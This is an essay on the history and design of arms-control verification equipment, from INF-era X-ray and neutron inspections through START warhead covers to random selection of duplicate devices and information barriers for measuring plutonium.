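Two decades before New START, American inspectors were using equipment that could have exposed a missile's design. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To verify compliance, the United States used an X-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory and neutron detectors at Soviet missile bases. The X-ray machine caused a confrontation in March 1990, but the neutron detectors, which measured actual warheads, seem to have caused much less trouble.

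Both devices had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages and three warheads, while the SS-25 had three stages, one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres, which put it outside the treaty. Both missiles travelled in sealed launch canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, taken from the official history of the inspections, American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and its factory at Votkinsk had assembled both missiles.

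### CargoScan at Votkinsk

Missiles left Votkinsk by rail before they received their warheads, so inspectors had to recognise them by their stages. CargoScan, the American X-ray machine, stood on a rail spur at the factory's exit. A cable pulled each railcar slowly past a narrow vertical beam, and the machine built up an image of the missile's second stage. The length and diameter of that stage showed whether the missile was an SS-20.

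A full X-ray would also have shown the inside of the rocket motor. The two governments therefore limited the image in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed on 21 December 1989. The image covered the length of the 307-centimetre cylinder of an SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres beyond one end and 7 beyond the other. It left out a band 139 centimetres high through the middle of the missile. Inspectors saw only strips along the top and bottom edges, which were enough to measure the stage.

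To enforce these limits, the host marked where on the railcar the beam should go on and off, and it could put up shielding and measure the beam with its own instruments. It also attached small radiation sensors to the car, inside and outside the permitted area. The two sides kept the sensors under joint control, tested two at random before each scan and read the sensors afterwards. If the image went beyond the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase it while the host watched, and then scan again.

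American experts tested CargoScan in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its magnetic tape storage, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety procedures. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection, according to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. He argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the machine, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

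On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to move the car to an inspection building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while their governments conferred. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviet Defence Ministry had threatened to fine the factory for late delivery, and that the Soviets put the cost of the delay at $27,000.

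On the evening of 9 March, factory officials announced that the missile was leaving immediately without a scan and that others would follow in the same way. Peterson said that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, as a separate treaty rule allowed. By torchlight the inspectors saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. The car then left. Two more missiles left the same day despite American objections. They were inspected manually, but apparently no one opened their canisters.

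US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the experts agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. The official history does not describe the changes but notes that CargoScan could still operate within the terms of the memorandum. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning missiles.

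Lifflander recalls that American officials called the episode an "ambiguity" and not a violation, but a March 1993 report to Congress listed it among six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, considered none of the six militarily significant and blamed them mostly on Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

### Secrecy, safety and the power to approve

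Of the three Soviet objections, the one about tape storage most clearly concerned leakage. The memorandum required the inspectors to erase any image that showed too much, but a copy on tape could survive the erasure and be easily carried away. Lifflander confirms that the Soviets worried about what design details the X-rays might reveal. They had let the inspectors look into an open canister, but this showed only the outside of the stages, not the motor's interior, and left no X-ray image to store.

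Lifflander recalls that the Soviets were wary of the effect of sending CargoScan's powerful X-rays through a motor full of solid fuel. This objection was within the scope of host certification, which covers safety as well as secrecy.

The objection to operating procedures probably involved both secrecy and practical matters. The memorandum had left at least two procedures to settle after the machine was installed. The two sides had three months from installation to finish testing two types of sensor for monitoring the edges of the beam. This monitoring protected Soviet secrets. They also had to agree on how to decide whether the machine was at fault when an image was poor, which mattered more for the inspectors' measurement and the factory's deliveries. Engineers had installed the X-ray source only in January, so the three months were not over when the first railcar appeared.

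The dispute was only about certification, and mainly about who could declare certification complete. None of the recorded objections concerned the machine's accuracy. The inspectors had little reason to doubt the machine, since they had supplied and calibrated it and could see its images.

Both sides could find support in the memorandum. It let inspectors start installing and using equipment once the two sides had signed a joint inventory, which favoured Peterson's view. But it also required them to stop if "it is established", at any time, that the equipment could do things unconnected with the treaty, and it did not specify who would establish this. The official history's chapter on June 1989 lists Soviet approval of the equipment and operating procedures as the last step before scanning could begin, which supports the Soviet view that a successful American test was not enough.

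The rules for the matching American site, a rocket plant at Magna in Utah, also suggest that the objections were more than a pretext. Soviet inspectors there could look at missile stages directly and measure them, so they had no X-ray machine. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in June that they measured vehicles with a striped pole, while the Americans at Votkinsk used an infrared scanner and a computer. If the Soviet Union later wanted an X-ray machine at Magna, the memorandum required it to explain beforehand how the machine would store data, avoid the forbidden parts of a missile and operate safely, and the two countries had to agree on how to use it. The United States, as host, had thus secured answers before installation to much the same questions that the Soviet Union was still raising afterwards.

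The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, was clearer about who decided. Its inspection annexes, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Annex 1*, let the host's escort impound monitoring equipment if the escort concluded that it could do things unconnected with monitoring. The escort had to give reasons, and if the inspectors disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document and could take the matter to a commission. Because the equipment stayed out of use during the dispute, this procedure settled the ambiguity in the host's favour. Hafemeister attributes START's 280-page length to the procedural problems under INF.

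### Counting neutrons at missile bases

The missiles at the converted bases carried warheads, which emit neutrons that pass through a missile's canister. Inspectors could distinguish a missile with three warheads from a missile with one by the pattern of neutrons outside the canister.

To find out what each pattern looked like, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 and took benchmark measurements, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on site. The December memorandum sets out the method in detail:

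1. The host presented nine canisters of each type, and the inspectors chose two of each to measure.
2. The two sides measured neutrons at 57 or more points on a half-metre grid below each canister, and at 16 points above and beside it.
3. They recorded, processed and plotted the data together, and each kept a signed copy.
4. The inspectors picked one measured canister of each type for the host to open, to confirm that it held the declared missile.

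The last step was important because a host that put the wrong missile in a benchmark canister could have corrupted every later comparison.

On later visits, the inspectors chose up to ten of the grid points and up to four points along the top of the canister. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark for the same point, the missile passed. With a benchmark of 200 counts, for example, any reading from 100 to 300 was acceptable. If any reading fell outside its range, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. After a false alarm, an honest host could therefore clear itself of suspicion, though it lost some time and had to let the inspectors briefly see a permitted missile.

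The host could accept this measurement, even on real warheads, because it was so crude. Like New START's later counter, the detector recorded no spectrum. The measurement mainly showed that the missile had one warhead and not three, which the inspectors already knew about the SS-25. Readings half a metre apart gave only a blurred picture of where the neutrons came from, and an ordinary inspection covered at most 14 points. Because both sides recorded the data, the host also knew exactly what the inspectors had obtained.

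The Soviet Union could also study the detector beforehand, under rules much like New START's. It chose one of three detectors to buy and could partly dismantle the other two with the inspecting side present.

The test's 50 per cent margin allowed for natural differences between missiles, but this crudeness also gave a cheat some room to disguise an SS-20 with shielding. Even if every canister passed, the inspectors picked one at the end of the visit, and the host had to open it. The host could not know in advance which one they would choose, and the check would work even if the host had tampered with the detector. If one canister in nine held an SS-20, a single opening would find it one time in nine, and six visits would give about an even chance of finding it.

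Under START, and later New START, inspectors used neutron detectors for a simpler purpose, to check objects declared non-nuclear. START did not provide for automatically opening an object to settle a doubtful result. For cruise missiles in containers, inspectors could also use a radiation source to check that the container was not blocking radiation from reaching the detector.

The two countries adjusted these rules several times. On 7 June 2005, for example, the treaty's commission signed an agreement on replacing the detectors, according to an American cable in Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005). Such agreements record changes to equipment and procedure, but no dispute over the detectors comparable to the one over CargoScan.

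### Warhead covers under START

The documented START disputes concerned warhead covers, which are much simpler than detectors. The treaty attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could look at the front of a missile to confirm that it carried no more than that number. The host could first cover the warheads, as long as the covers did not prevent the inspectors from checking the number. The inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. They then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered warheads from a place the escort chose, no more than five metres away.

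Such a cover works like an information barrier without electronics, since it should hide the warheads' shape but reveal how many there are. If it is too large or too loose, it could also hide an extra warhead. This problem arose with both sides' missiles.

The American case involved the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that no Trident II carried more than eight warheads. To resolve concerns about the count, it had held a demonstration in Georgia in February 2005 and now agreed to an extra measurement at inspections, but it did not offer to remove the missile's hard cover. American staff would measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor while the inspectors watched. The result had to be within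 three centimetres of the benchmark, which was 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the configuration.

In the Russian case, the United States was inspecting the SS-25. Russia demonstrated its cover in February 2006, and the two sides recorded four of its dimensions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes how inspectors would check that later covers matched. They would measure the same four dimensions, allowing a difference of up to 5 per cent. The escorts would thread a wire cable through every part of the cover's rear frame, so that nobody could take it apart, and tie a cord around one of the frame's spokes. The inspectors would seal both. During the 15-minute viewing, the sealed ends of the cord would hang outside the cover, showing that the frame was the one the inspectors had measured. Afterwards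 the inspectors would check the cable, cord and seals again.

In both cases, the host kept its warheads covered and the inspectors received evidence about the cover. The parties agreed that inspectors would report having "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. The measurements could show only that the cover fitted as it had at the demonstration, so their value depended on how convincing the demonstration had been. The United States could also reopen the SS-25 question. The arrangement would take full effect only if the United States had not raised an unresolved problem with the count through diplomatic channels within 30 days of the first inspection under the new rules.

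Accounts of the State Department's July 2010 compliance report differ in emphasis. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010) noted that the report was the department's first since 2005 and stressed that it found Russia in compliance with START, which had expired the previous December. The Washington Times (2010) stressed that the report listed past Russian violations, including the blocking of inspections of warheads on mobile missiles. The SS-25 was a mobile missile, so the covers may have been part of that complaint. Both accounts can be right, because a past violation may have ended before the treaty did. In the passage that The Washington Times quotes, the State Department considered several newer issues closed and attributed a number of the others to "different interpretations" of the inspection rules.

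## Random selection and destructive inspection of duplicates

Before a New START inspection, the host could study a sample of the inspectors' neutron detector in private. But the inspecting country chose the sample, and a country that planned to spy would have sent a clean one. Random selection closes this gap because nobody knows in advance which of several identical devices the parties will use. Once chance or one side's free choice has determined which device to use, the others are available for teardown, a destructive laboratory inspection. Tolk notes that examiners are free to ruin these samples because they never return to service.

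A party that can examine a duplicate in private for months has less need to be the last to have private access to the device itself. The prospect of a teardown should also deter tampering because, as Kouzes and colleagues point out, anyone who alters a module knows that the other side will examine one of the same kind in its own laboratory. They would apply the method to whole systems or single components, such as memory chips and the radioactive sources used for testing.

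### The two-set rule of 1990

The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* used random selection and destructive inspection of duplicates to protect the host from the inspectors' cables and recorders. In CORRTEX, the American system, the cable lay about 30 feet from the hole that held the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification*.

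For the sensing cables, the recording station, the timing devices and the command post with its computers, the inspecting country had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. They had to arrive at least 45 days before the inspectors began installing the cables. For less sensitive items, such as calibration instruments, the country could send one set or two. When two sets of recorders and computers arrived, the procedure was as follows:

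1. The host chose one set for the inspectors to use and added its own seals to the containers, which kept the inspectors' seals.
2. With both sides present, the inspectors' seals came off the other set, and the host could examine that set alone for up to 30 days.
3. The host transported the chosen set to the test site. The inspectors could travel with it, and both sides checked their seals before opening it.

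The host could choose in any way that the inspectors could not predict, so it did not need to draw lots. It could search for hidden transmitters in private, and the inspectors still received equipment that the host had never been allowed to open alone.

The protocol added a shuffle for the sensing cables. With the inspectors watching, the host mixed the cables from both sets, divided them at random into two new sets and chose one of these for use. If each original set had four cables and the inspectors had doctored all four in one set, the host would choose the doctored set half the time without the shuffle. With the shuffle, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four doctored cables ended up in the set for use. Otherwise, the host would have at least one of them to examine. The shuffle gives no extra protection against a plan that needs only one doctored cable, which would still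 have an even chance of escaping examination.

The host could cut up to 150 metres of cable out of the set it was examining. It could also inspect the cables chosen for use, without damaging them, to confirm that they were built the same way, because what it learned from the first set applied to the second only if the two matched. Other tests checked that the cables would not let radioactive gas escape to the surface. After these tests, the inspectors could ask the host to supply suitable cables, but they would then have relied on sensors from the country they were checking.

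If an inspecting country doctored one of two complete sets of recorders, there was an even chance that the host would examine the clean set and leave the doctored one for use. The host could still thwart a hidden recorder by examining the used equipment and erasing its memory, but this would be too late to stop a transmitter that had sent its data out during the test. The host also chose between two copies of the recorded data, on the same principle.

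### The Los Alamos procedure

In warhead verification, where the host has last access to the detector, the inspector should make the choice. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, a 2010 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, described the basic idea. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues expanded it into a procedure with six steps:

1. The two parties design the measurement system together, cooperate as far as possible in building and testing it, and each keep an identical reference copy.
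2. The host certifies several copies, using whatever private checks it wants.
3. The inspector randomly selects one copy for the visit and at least one to take home. Any others become spares under the seals of both parties.
4. The inspector examines the copies it has taken home.
5. The parties jointly test the copy selected for the visit.
6. They use that copy to measure the host's items.

The host gains confidence from the joint design and from certifying every copy, so it does not matter to the host which copy the inspector selects. The inspector gains confidence from the joint design, the selection, the laboratory examination and the test before use. The simplest laboratory examination checks that the device matches its documented design exactly. The 2010 paper argues that the inspector could reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely with enough time and access.

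The joint test in step 5 is a weaker check. Warhead components contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium, so a realistic test needs similar quantities from the host's own stock. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to see how an inspector could put one of several test objects into the system without the host knowing which one. They suggested using a generator to imitate the detectors' electrical pulses, but this would leave the detectors untested.

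The procedure also requires both sides to guard the copies. The host must guard them from the moment it certifies them, in case the inspector adds something. The inspector must guard the copy that stays in the host's facility for the visit, as well as the copies on their way home, which a cheating host would want to swap for clean ones. The 2010 paper concludes that random selection "changes the problem". The inspector gets more time and better access, but must show that neither copy has changed since the selection.

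Random selection and inspection are easier when equipment is built from small modules. The 2010 paper describes a neutron counter that the parties would assemble from six polyethylene slabs. An inspector could select and examine one or two slabs without shipping home a whole counter, and duplicate slabs would be cheaper to make than duplicate counters. A part's size matters more than its complexity, because the laboratory has plenty of time to study a complicated part if it can get the part home. But very small parts are easy to lose track of.

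The procedure does not specify how long the inspector should wait between taking copies home and using the selected one. If the inspector waits for the laboratory's results, the selected copy could spend months in the host's building. An inspector who uses it immediately may discover tampering only after giving the host credit for a dismantled warhead.

### How many duplicates to examine

A simple calculation shows how much protection teardowns provide. Suppose that the host has tampered with a fraction p of a large batch. The inspector selects one copy for use and tears down m others, and each teardown of an altered copy has a probability d of finding the tampering. The copy in use is altered with probability p. A single teardown finds something with probability pd, because the copy has to be altered and the examiners have to notice. All m teardowns therefore find nothing with probability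 (1 − pd)^m, and the host cheats undetected with probability

p × (1 − pd)^m.

Altering more copies makes the inspector more likely to use an altered one, but it also makes the laboratory more likely to find one. The host does best to alter a fraction p = 1/(d(m + 1)) of the copies, or all of them if that expression is greater than 1.

| Teardowns (m) | Chance of noticing an altered copy (d) | Host's best fraction (p) | Host cheats undetected | Inspector finds tampering |
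|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 8.2% | 59% |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 3.9% | 61% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 16% | 59% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 66% | 34% |

In the remaining cases, the inspector finds nothing but also happens to use a clean copy, so the host gains nothing.

If a teardown always detects an alteration, a host facing four teardowns is at least four times as likely to be caught as to succeed, however few copies it alters. More generally, with m teardowns that each detect an alteration with probability d, the ratio is at least m times d. After the first few, extra teardowns bring smaller gains, since doubling their number only about halves the host's chance of success.

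The quality of the examination matters as much as the number of copies examined. If the laboratory detects only one altered copy in ten, the host's best plan against four teardowns is to alter every copy, which succeeds 66 per cent of the time. Four perfect teardowns would limit the host's chance of success to 8.2 per cent, and this laboratory would need about 45 teardowns to match that. But the host has to guess the laboratory's detection rate, and Kouzes and colleagues think that not knowing all the inspector's methods would help deter the host from cheating. If the host altered every copy because it expected a detection rate of 10 per cent, and the true rate were 50 per cent, it would get past four teardowns only 6 per cent of the time.

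The formula would apply equally to a sample from a large stock of AI chips, but small batches are less favourable to the inspector. If there are only five copies, and the inspector uses one and perfectly examines the other four, a host that alters a single copy succeeds one time in five, because when the inspector uses the altered copy, the four examined copies are all unaltered. If there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one, examines four and leaves five untouched, the host's best chance falls to 11 per cent. Unopened spares therefore still help the inspector, because they make it less likely that any one altered copy will be the one used.

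Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, analyze a small-batch case in which the host fears tampering. The inspector supplies n copies of the instruments, the host may take apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. If the host finds any tampering in the copies it opens, the inspector can get two malicious copies through with probability 2/(n(n − 1)), which is one in 45 for ten copies. But the inspector may need only one malicious copy, which would be left unopened one time in five in a batch of ten, so this scheme gives the host less protection than the formula suggests.

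### Flaws common to every copy

These calculations treat each teardown as an independent chance to notice the tampering, which is reasonable if examiners miss things by accident. But if they miss a flaw because they do not recognise it, they will probably miss it in every copy. If the host puts such a flaw into every copy and the laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of recognising it, the host succeeds 90 per cent of the time, whether the inspector tears down one copy or forty. More copies then help only if the inspector tries different methods on them or gives them to different teams.

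Comparing the copies with one another does not expose a flaw they all share, and neither does comparing them with a reference copy from the same source. Vavrek and colleagues mention two software attacks that could introduce such a flaw. In the "Trusting Trust" attack, someone doctors the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that clean source code produces a malicious program. In the xz attack, which came to light in 2024, a contributor who had won the trust of an open-source project hid a backdoor in a compression library that many Linux systems used.

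Tolk recommends buying hardware and software, including compilers, anonymously wherever possible, so that an adversary does not know which items to alter. He also suggests buying enough processors and memory chips for the whole inspection regime and, where practical, taking them from a single production lot. A single lot simplifies inspection because all the chips should look the same. It also makes anonymous buying more important, because an adversary with access to that lot could alter every chip. Joint design provides some protection against a flaw in the plans, as long as each party understands the parts the other proposed.

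Duplicates also let an inspector search more thoroughly for a hidden switch without opening the equipment. Vavrek and colleagues suggest running different sequences of their random tests on several copies at once, which would cover more possible triggers in the same time. But if the switch responds only to plutonium, tests with an ordinary laboratory source will miss it on every copy. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might need standard uranium or plutonium sources, which are harder to handle in the field.

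### Seals and the time after selection

A host can leave every copy clean until the inspector has chosen one for the measurement, then alter that one. Tearing down the other copies will not reveal the change, however many there are. The inspector therefore has to rely on whatever protects the chosen copy until the measurement, which in most plans includes seals.

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner conclude that many seal programmes, nuclear and non-nuclear, were largely "security theater", a term coined by the security expert Bruce Schneier for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to stop an attacker. Johnston and Warner belonged to a team at Argonne National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in security equipment, and they had studied many hundreds of seals. The seals usually had serious design flaws and were easy to fake. The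 rules for using them were inadequate, and the people who installed and inspected them almost always lacked the training to detect tampering reliably.

Johnston and Warner also offer a checklist of 25 warning signs of security theatre. They judge that 16 often apply to nuclear seal programmes, 17 are likely to apply to information barriers, and only six typically apply to the rule that two people must be present during sensitive work. These scores are weaker evidence than their experience of defeating seals, because several of the signs, such as pride in a technology or urgency to field it, describe the people promoting a measure and are little help in judging how easily an attacker could defeat it.

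These critics say better seals are possible, given time, money and a willingness to admit the problem. Engel and Danagoulian point to seals with reflective particles, whose physical randomness is meant to prevent anyone from breaking a seal and replacing it with a copy. But even a seal that nobody can copy is useless if the inspector does not check it properly, or if the host can reach the device without disturbing the seal.

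The parties could depend less on seals by selecting a copy immediately before the measurement and staying with it until the measurement ends. The teardowns would then follow the measurement, so the inspector might learn of tampering only after accepting a false result. Selecting late still seems the better choice for a treaty that runs for years, because a host that knows a teardown will follow has reason not to tamper. If the host instead had the chosen copy to itself for months, it could alter that copy without any risk that the teardowns would reveal it.

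### Cost and the device that has measured a secret

Random selection multiplies equipment costs because the parties have to build extra copies, the host has to certify each one, and the inspector destroys some. MacArthur and colleagues warned in 2012 that the method could become "cumbersome and expensive" if carried to extremes, and that its practicalities were not well understood.

Secrecy limits when inspectors can use random selection. According to Tolk, they cannot apply it to a device once the device has measured a sensitive item. The device stays with the host, so a host that gets an altered detector through the selection also keeps the best evidence of the alteration.

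The parties can keep a used detector at the site under seal for the next visit or select a new one each time. If they keep the old detector, one successful deception could compromise the measurement of every warhead it is later used on. With a new selection from a large batch and four perfect teardowns at each visit, the host's chance of deceiving the inspector twice in a row falls from 8.2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But each visit then uses up at least five detectors, four for teardown and one for measurement, which the inspector can never take home.

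## Information barriers in US–Russian warhead verification

INF inspectors could use a crude neutron count because they only had to tell one type of missile from another. Confirming that a sealed container holds a warhead, or the plutonium from one, takes a much more detailed measurement, which can reveal the warhead's design. Each isotope that emits gamma rays does so at its own energies, so a gamma-ray spectrum, which records how many rays arrive at each energy, shows the plutonium's mixture of isotopes. Russia classifies that mixture, although the United States declassified its own in 1964. Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development*, quotes American laboratory experts on what else they could learn from a spectrum, including a lower limit on the plutonium's mass, the time since its preparation and the thickness of the material around it.

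### Attributes and templates

Designers have reduced warhead verification measurements to a yes or no in two ways. An attribute measurement tests whether an item passes agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template measurement compares the item with a reference item that both sides have accepted as genuine.

Templates are more specific. The spectrum depends on the amount and shape of the nuclear material and on everything around it, so a close match shows an item's type but does not distinguish between two warheads of the same type. But the parties must agree that the reference item is genuine and then store its secret record between visits. Nicholas and colleagues point out that a cheat needs to fool the system only once, when the parties record the template. The INF benchmarks carried the same risk.

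Attribute checks require neither a reference item nor a stored secret, but they are coarse because their thresholds have to be public. The United States could announce a threshold of 500 grams because it had already disclosed that every plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) in its arsenal contains at least that much. A host could therefore put slightly more than 500 grams in the container, keep the rest of the pit and still pass.

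Until 1999, templates were the leading candidate for verifying warhead dismantlement. According to Bukharin, the focus shifted to attributes mainly because the two countries urgently needed a way to confirm that plutonium at the Mayak storage facility came from weapons. American experts also disagreed about how to establish a template and keep it safe.

### A plutonium test from detector to lamp

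To test for a minimum mass, the equipment first estimates how much plutonium-240 the container holds. This minor isotope fissions spontaneously, and a single fission can release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the container with detector tubes and records how often neutrons arrive in twos and threes, which helps to separate fission from other sources of neutrons. A gamma-ray detector measures what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. The total mass is then

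mass of plutonium-240 ÷ share of plutonium-240.

*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a Russian test source containing 3,500 grams of plutonium, 6.6 per cent of it plutonium-240. The counter should measure 231 grams of that isotope, and dividing by 0.066 gives the total plutonium mass of 3,500 grams. The lamp turns green because this total is above the 2,000-gram threshold.

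| Stage | How a secret could escape | How a false result could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors record neutrons and gamma rays | Somebody copies the spectrum or picks up stray signals from a cable | The host presents a substitute or adds another neutron source |
| Computers calculate the composition and mass | The figures stay in memory after the measurement | Altered software changes a figure |
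| The equipment compares the mass with the threshold | Repeated tests against different thresholds narrow down the mass | Somebody lowers the threshold |
| The lamp lights up | A hidden signal accompanies the agreed result | A hidden switch turns the lamp green regardless of the mass |

A host that wanted to cheat would have good reason to falsify the calculated share of plutonium-240. Suppose the host presents only 1,100 grams of the same plutonium, which contains 72.6 grams of plutonium-240. If altered software halves the calculated share from 6.6 to 3.3 per cent, the calculated mass doubles to 2,200 grams and passes. A separate lamp for the plutonium's composition would also stay green, because weapons-grade plutonium has a low share of plutonium-240.

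### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let IAEA inspectors verify plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) reports that a joint working group considered four levels of ambition. The least ambitious covered only plutonium from which the host had removed every classified property, and the most ambitious followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The group decided to accept plutonium in classified forms without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.

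The group reviewed every measurement method it could think of and concluded that the raw data from any of them could reveal weapon secrets. It settled on three attributes:

- Plutonium is present.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less.
- The mass exceeds a minimum agreed for each facility.

American, Russian and IAEA specialists provisionally agreed on requirements for a device to test these attributes (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*). The device would have no hard drives, store its programs in read-only memory, and lose all secret data when the power went off. Operators could use only simple switches. The neutron and gamma-ray detectors would preferably run at the same time, so that the computers held secret data as briefly as possible.

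Authentication was harder to design. An inspector normally tests an instrument on samples of known composition, ideally taken from the stock to be verified. Because the stock was secret, the inspector could use only unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike it. To reduce the dependence on samples, Langner and colleagues suggested a pulse generator like the one MacArthur and colleagues later proposed.

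American laboratories built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999. Both this prototype and its 2000 successor had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues proposed letting the host read error codes privately, through a one-way output that would prevent the host from tampering. The inspector would still have to take the host's word that the equipment had failed, and a dishonest host could blame an unwelcome red light on a fault.

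The working group considered two ways to authenticate the final equipment. The IAEA could build it, but the two states might then need 18 months to review it. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA could take one away to examine and put the others under seal. The group thought the second option was more workable, but according to Cliff and colleagues, authentication was still unresolved when the Initiative ended in 2002.

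### The demonstration of August 2000

The second prototype was an American project outside the Initiative, though many of the same specialists took part. On 16 August 2000, Russian officials at Los Alamos watched it measure an American weapon pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* records that it confirmed the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium without releasing classified information. The system tested six attributes, which Bukharin lists with their thresholds:

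| Attribute | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Gamma-ray peaks at least five standard deviations above background |
| Composition | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Absence of oxide | Less than 10 per cent plutonium oxide |
| Age | Separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | Each of eight groups of neutron detectors within 15 per cent of their average |

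The last three attributes help to distinguish a pit from ordinary plutonium, since a pit should be old, metallic and symmetrical. The designers limited the secrets inside the machine by analysing only three narrow parts of the gamma-ray spectrum. Bukharin writes that by 2001 nobody had developed a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium itself that could be measured from its natural radiation alone.

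The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium items in open mode and then the pit in secure mode. They then remeasured one of the unclassified items, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode. The visitors could therefore compare the lamps in the two modes, but they could not rule out a hidden switch that responded only to the pit. Nicholas and colleagues call the pit measurement the only one of its kind ever performed, and cite it as evidence that certification is feasible. The evidence for authentication is much weaker. MacArthur and colleagues class the system as "host-driven", meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies it before the other side can try to authenticate it, often with very limited opportunity to do so.

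### TRADS and TRIS

Sandia meanwhile developed two portable systems, one for attributes and one for templates. Both used a "trusted processor", a welded steel canister containing two small computers separated by a steel plate. The red computer handled the secret data, and the black one handled the keypad and display. In the template system, the two computers communicated by light through pinholes in the plate, and once the red computer held secret data, it could send only numerical codes. The black computer displayed a fixed message for each code.

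Sandia tested the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) in 1999 at Pantex, an American warhead plant in Texas. According to Seager's *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007), Sandia developed it for START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia expected but never concluded. A multiplicity counter has to surround the item, so one for a whole warhead is large and expensive. TRADS instead used a single gamma-ray detector, placed one metre from the item's centre line for ten minutes.

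This convenience made TRADS less accurate, because plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays and a detector mostly registers those from the surface. TRADS therefore estimated the smallest mass that could have produced the spectrum. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, report that it worked well on a thin plate, estimating about 330 grams of plutonium-239 when the plate held 375. For a solid ball with 2,230 grams, it estimated only 290. An honest host could pass with the ball only if the threshold were below 290 grams, but a cheat could then pass with a thin plate of about a seventh of the ball's mass.

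The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia developed from 1999 to 2001, avoided this problem by comparing each item with a template. It built on a method that Pantex had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of stored pits. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes sorting the gamma rays into 17 energy channels, while *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) lists only 16, probably because Sandia's list combines two ranges into one group. For each group, TRIS divided the difference between the item and the template by its uncertainty and squared the result. It then roughly averaged the squares and confirmed the item if the average was below 4, which allowed a typical difference of up to about twice the uncertainty. The uncertainties included a margin for normal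 variation between items of the same type, so that an honest host would not fail too easily.

Because the host would supply TRIS, Sandia gave the inspector three main checks:

- A scanner recorded the random crystal patterns in the canister's welds, which identified the canister and could reveal holes invisible to the eye. A scan took about ten minutes.
- The inspector typed in a number, and each computer combined it with its own software to calculate a hash. The result had to match that of an identical processor with software known to be correct.
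- The host and the inspector each supplied a secret random number, from which the red computer generated a key to sign the template. The key disappeared when the power went off, so neither party could sign a replacement later.

The signatures were made with the Digital Signature Algorithm, which allows messages to be hidden in them, but TRIS stored each signature with its template on the red side, where the inspector could not access it. A valid signature could not show that the original item was genuine.

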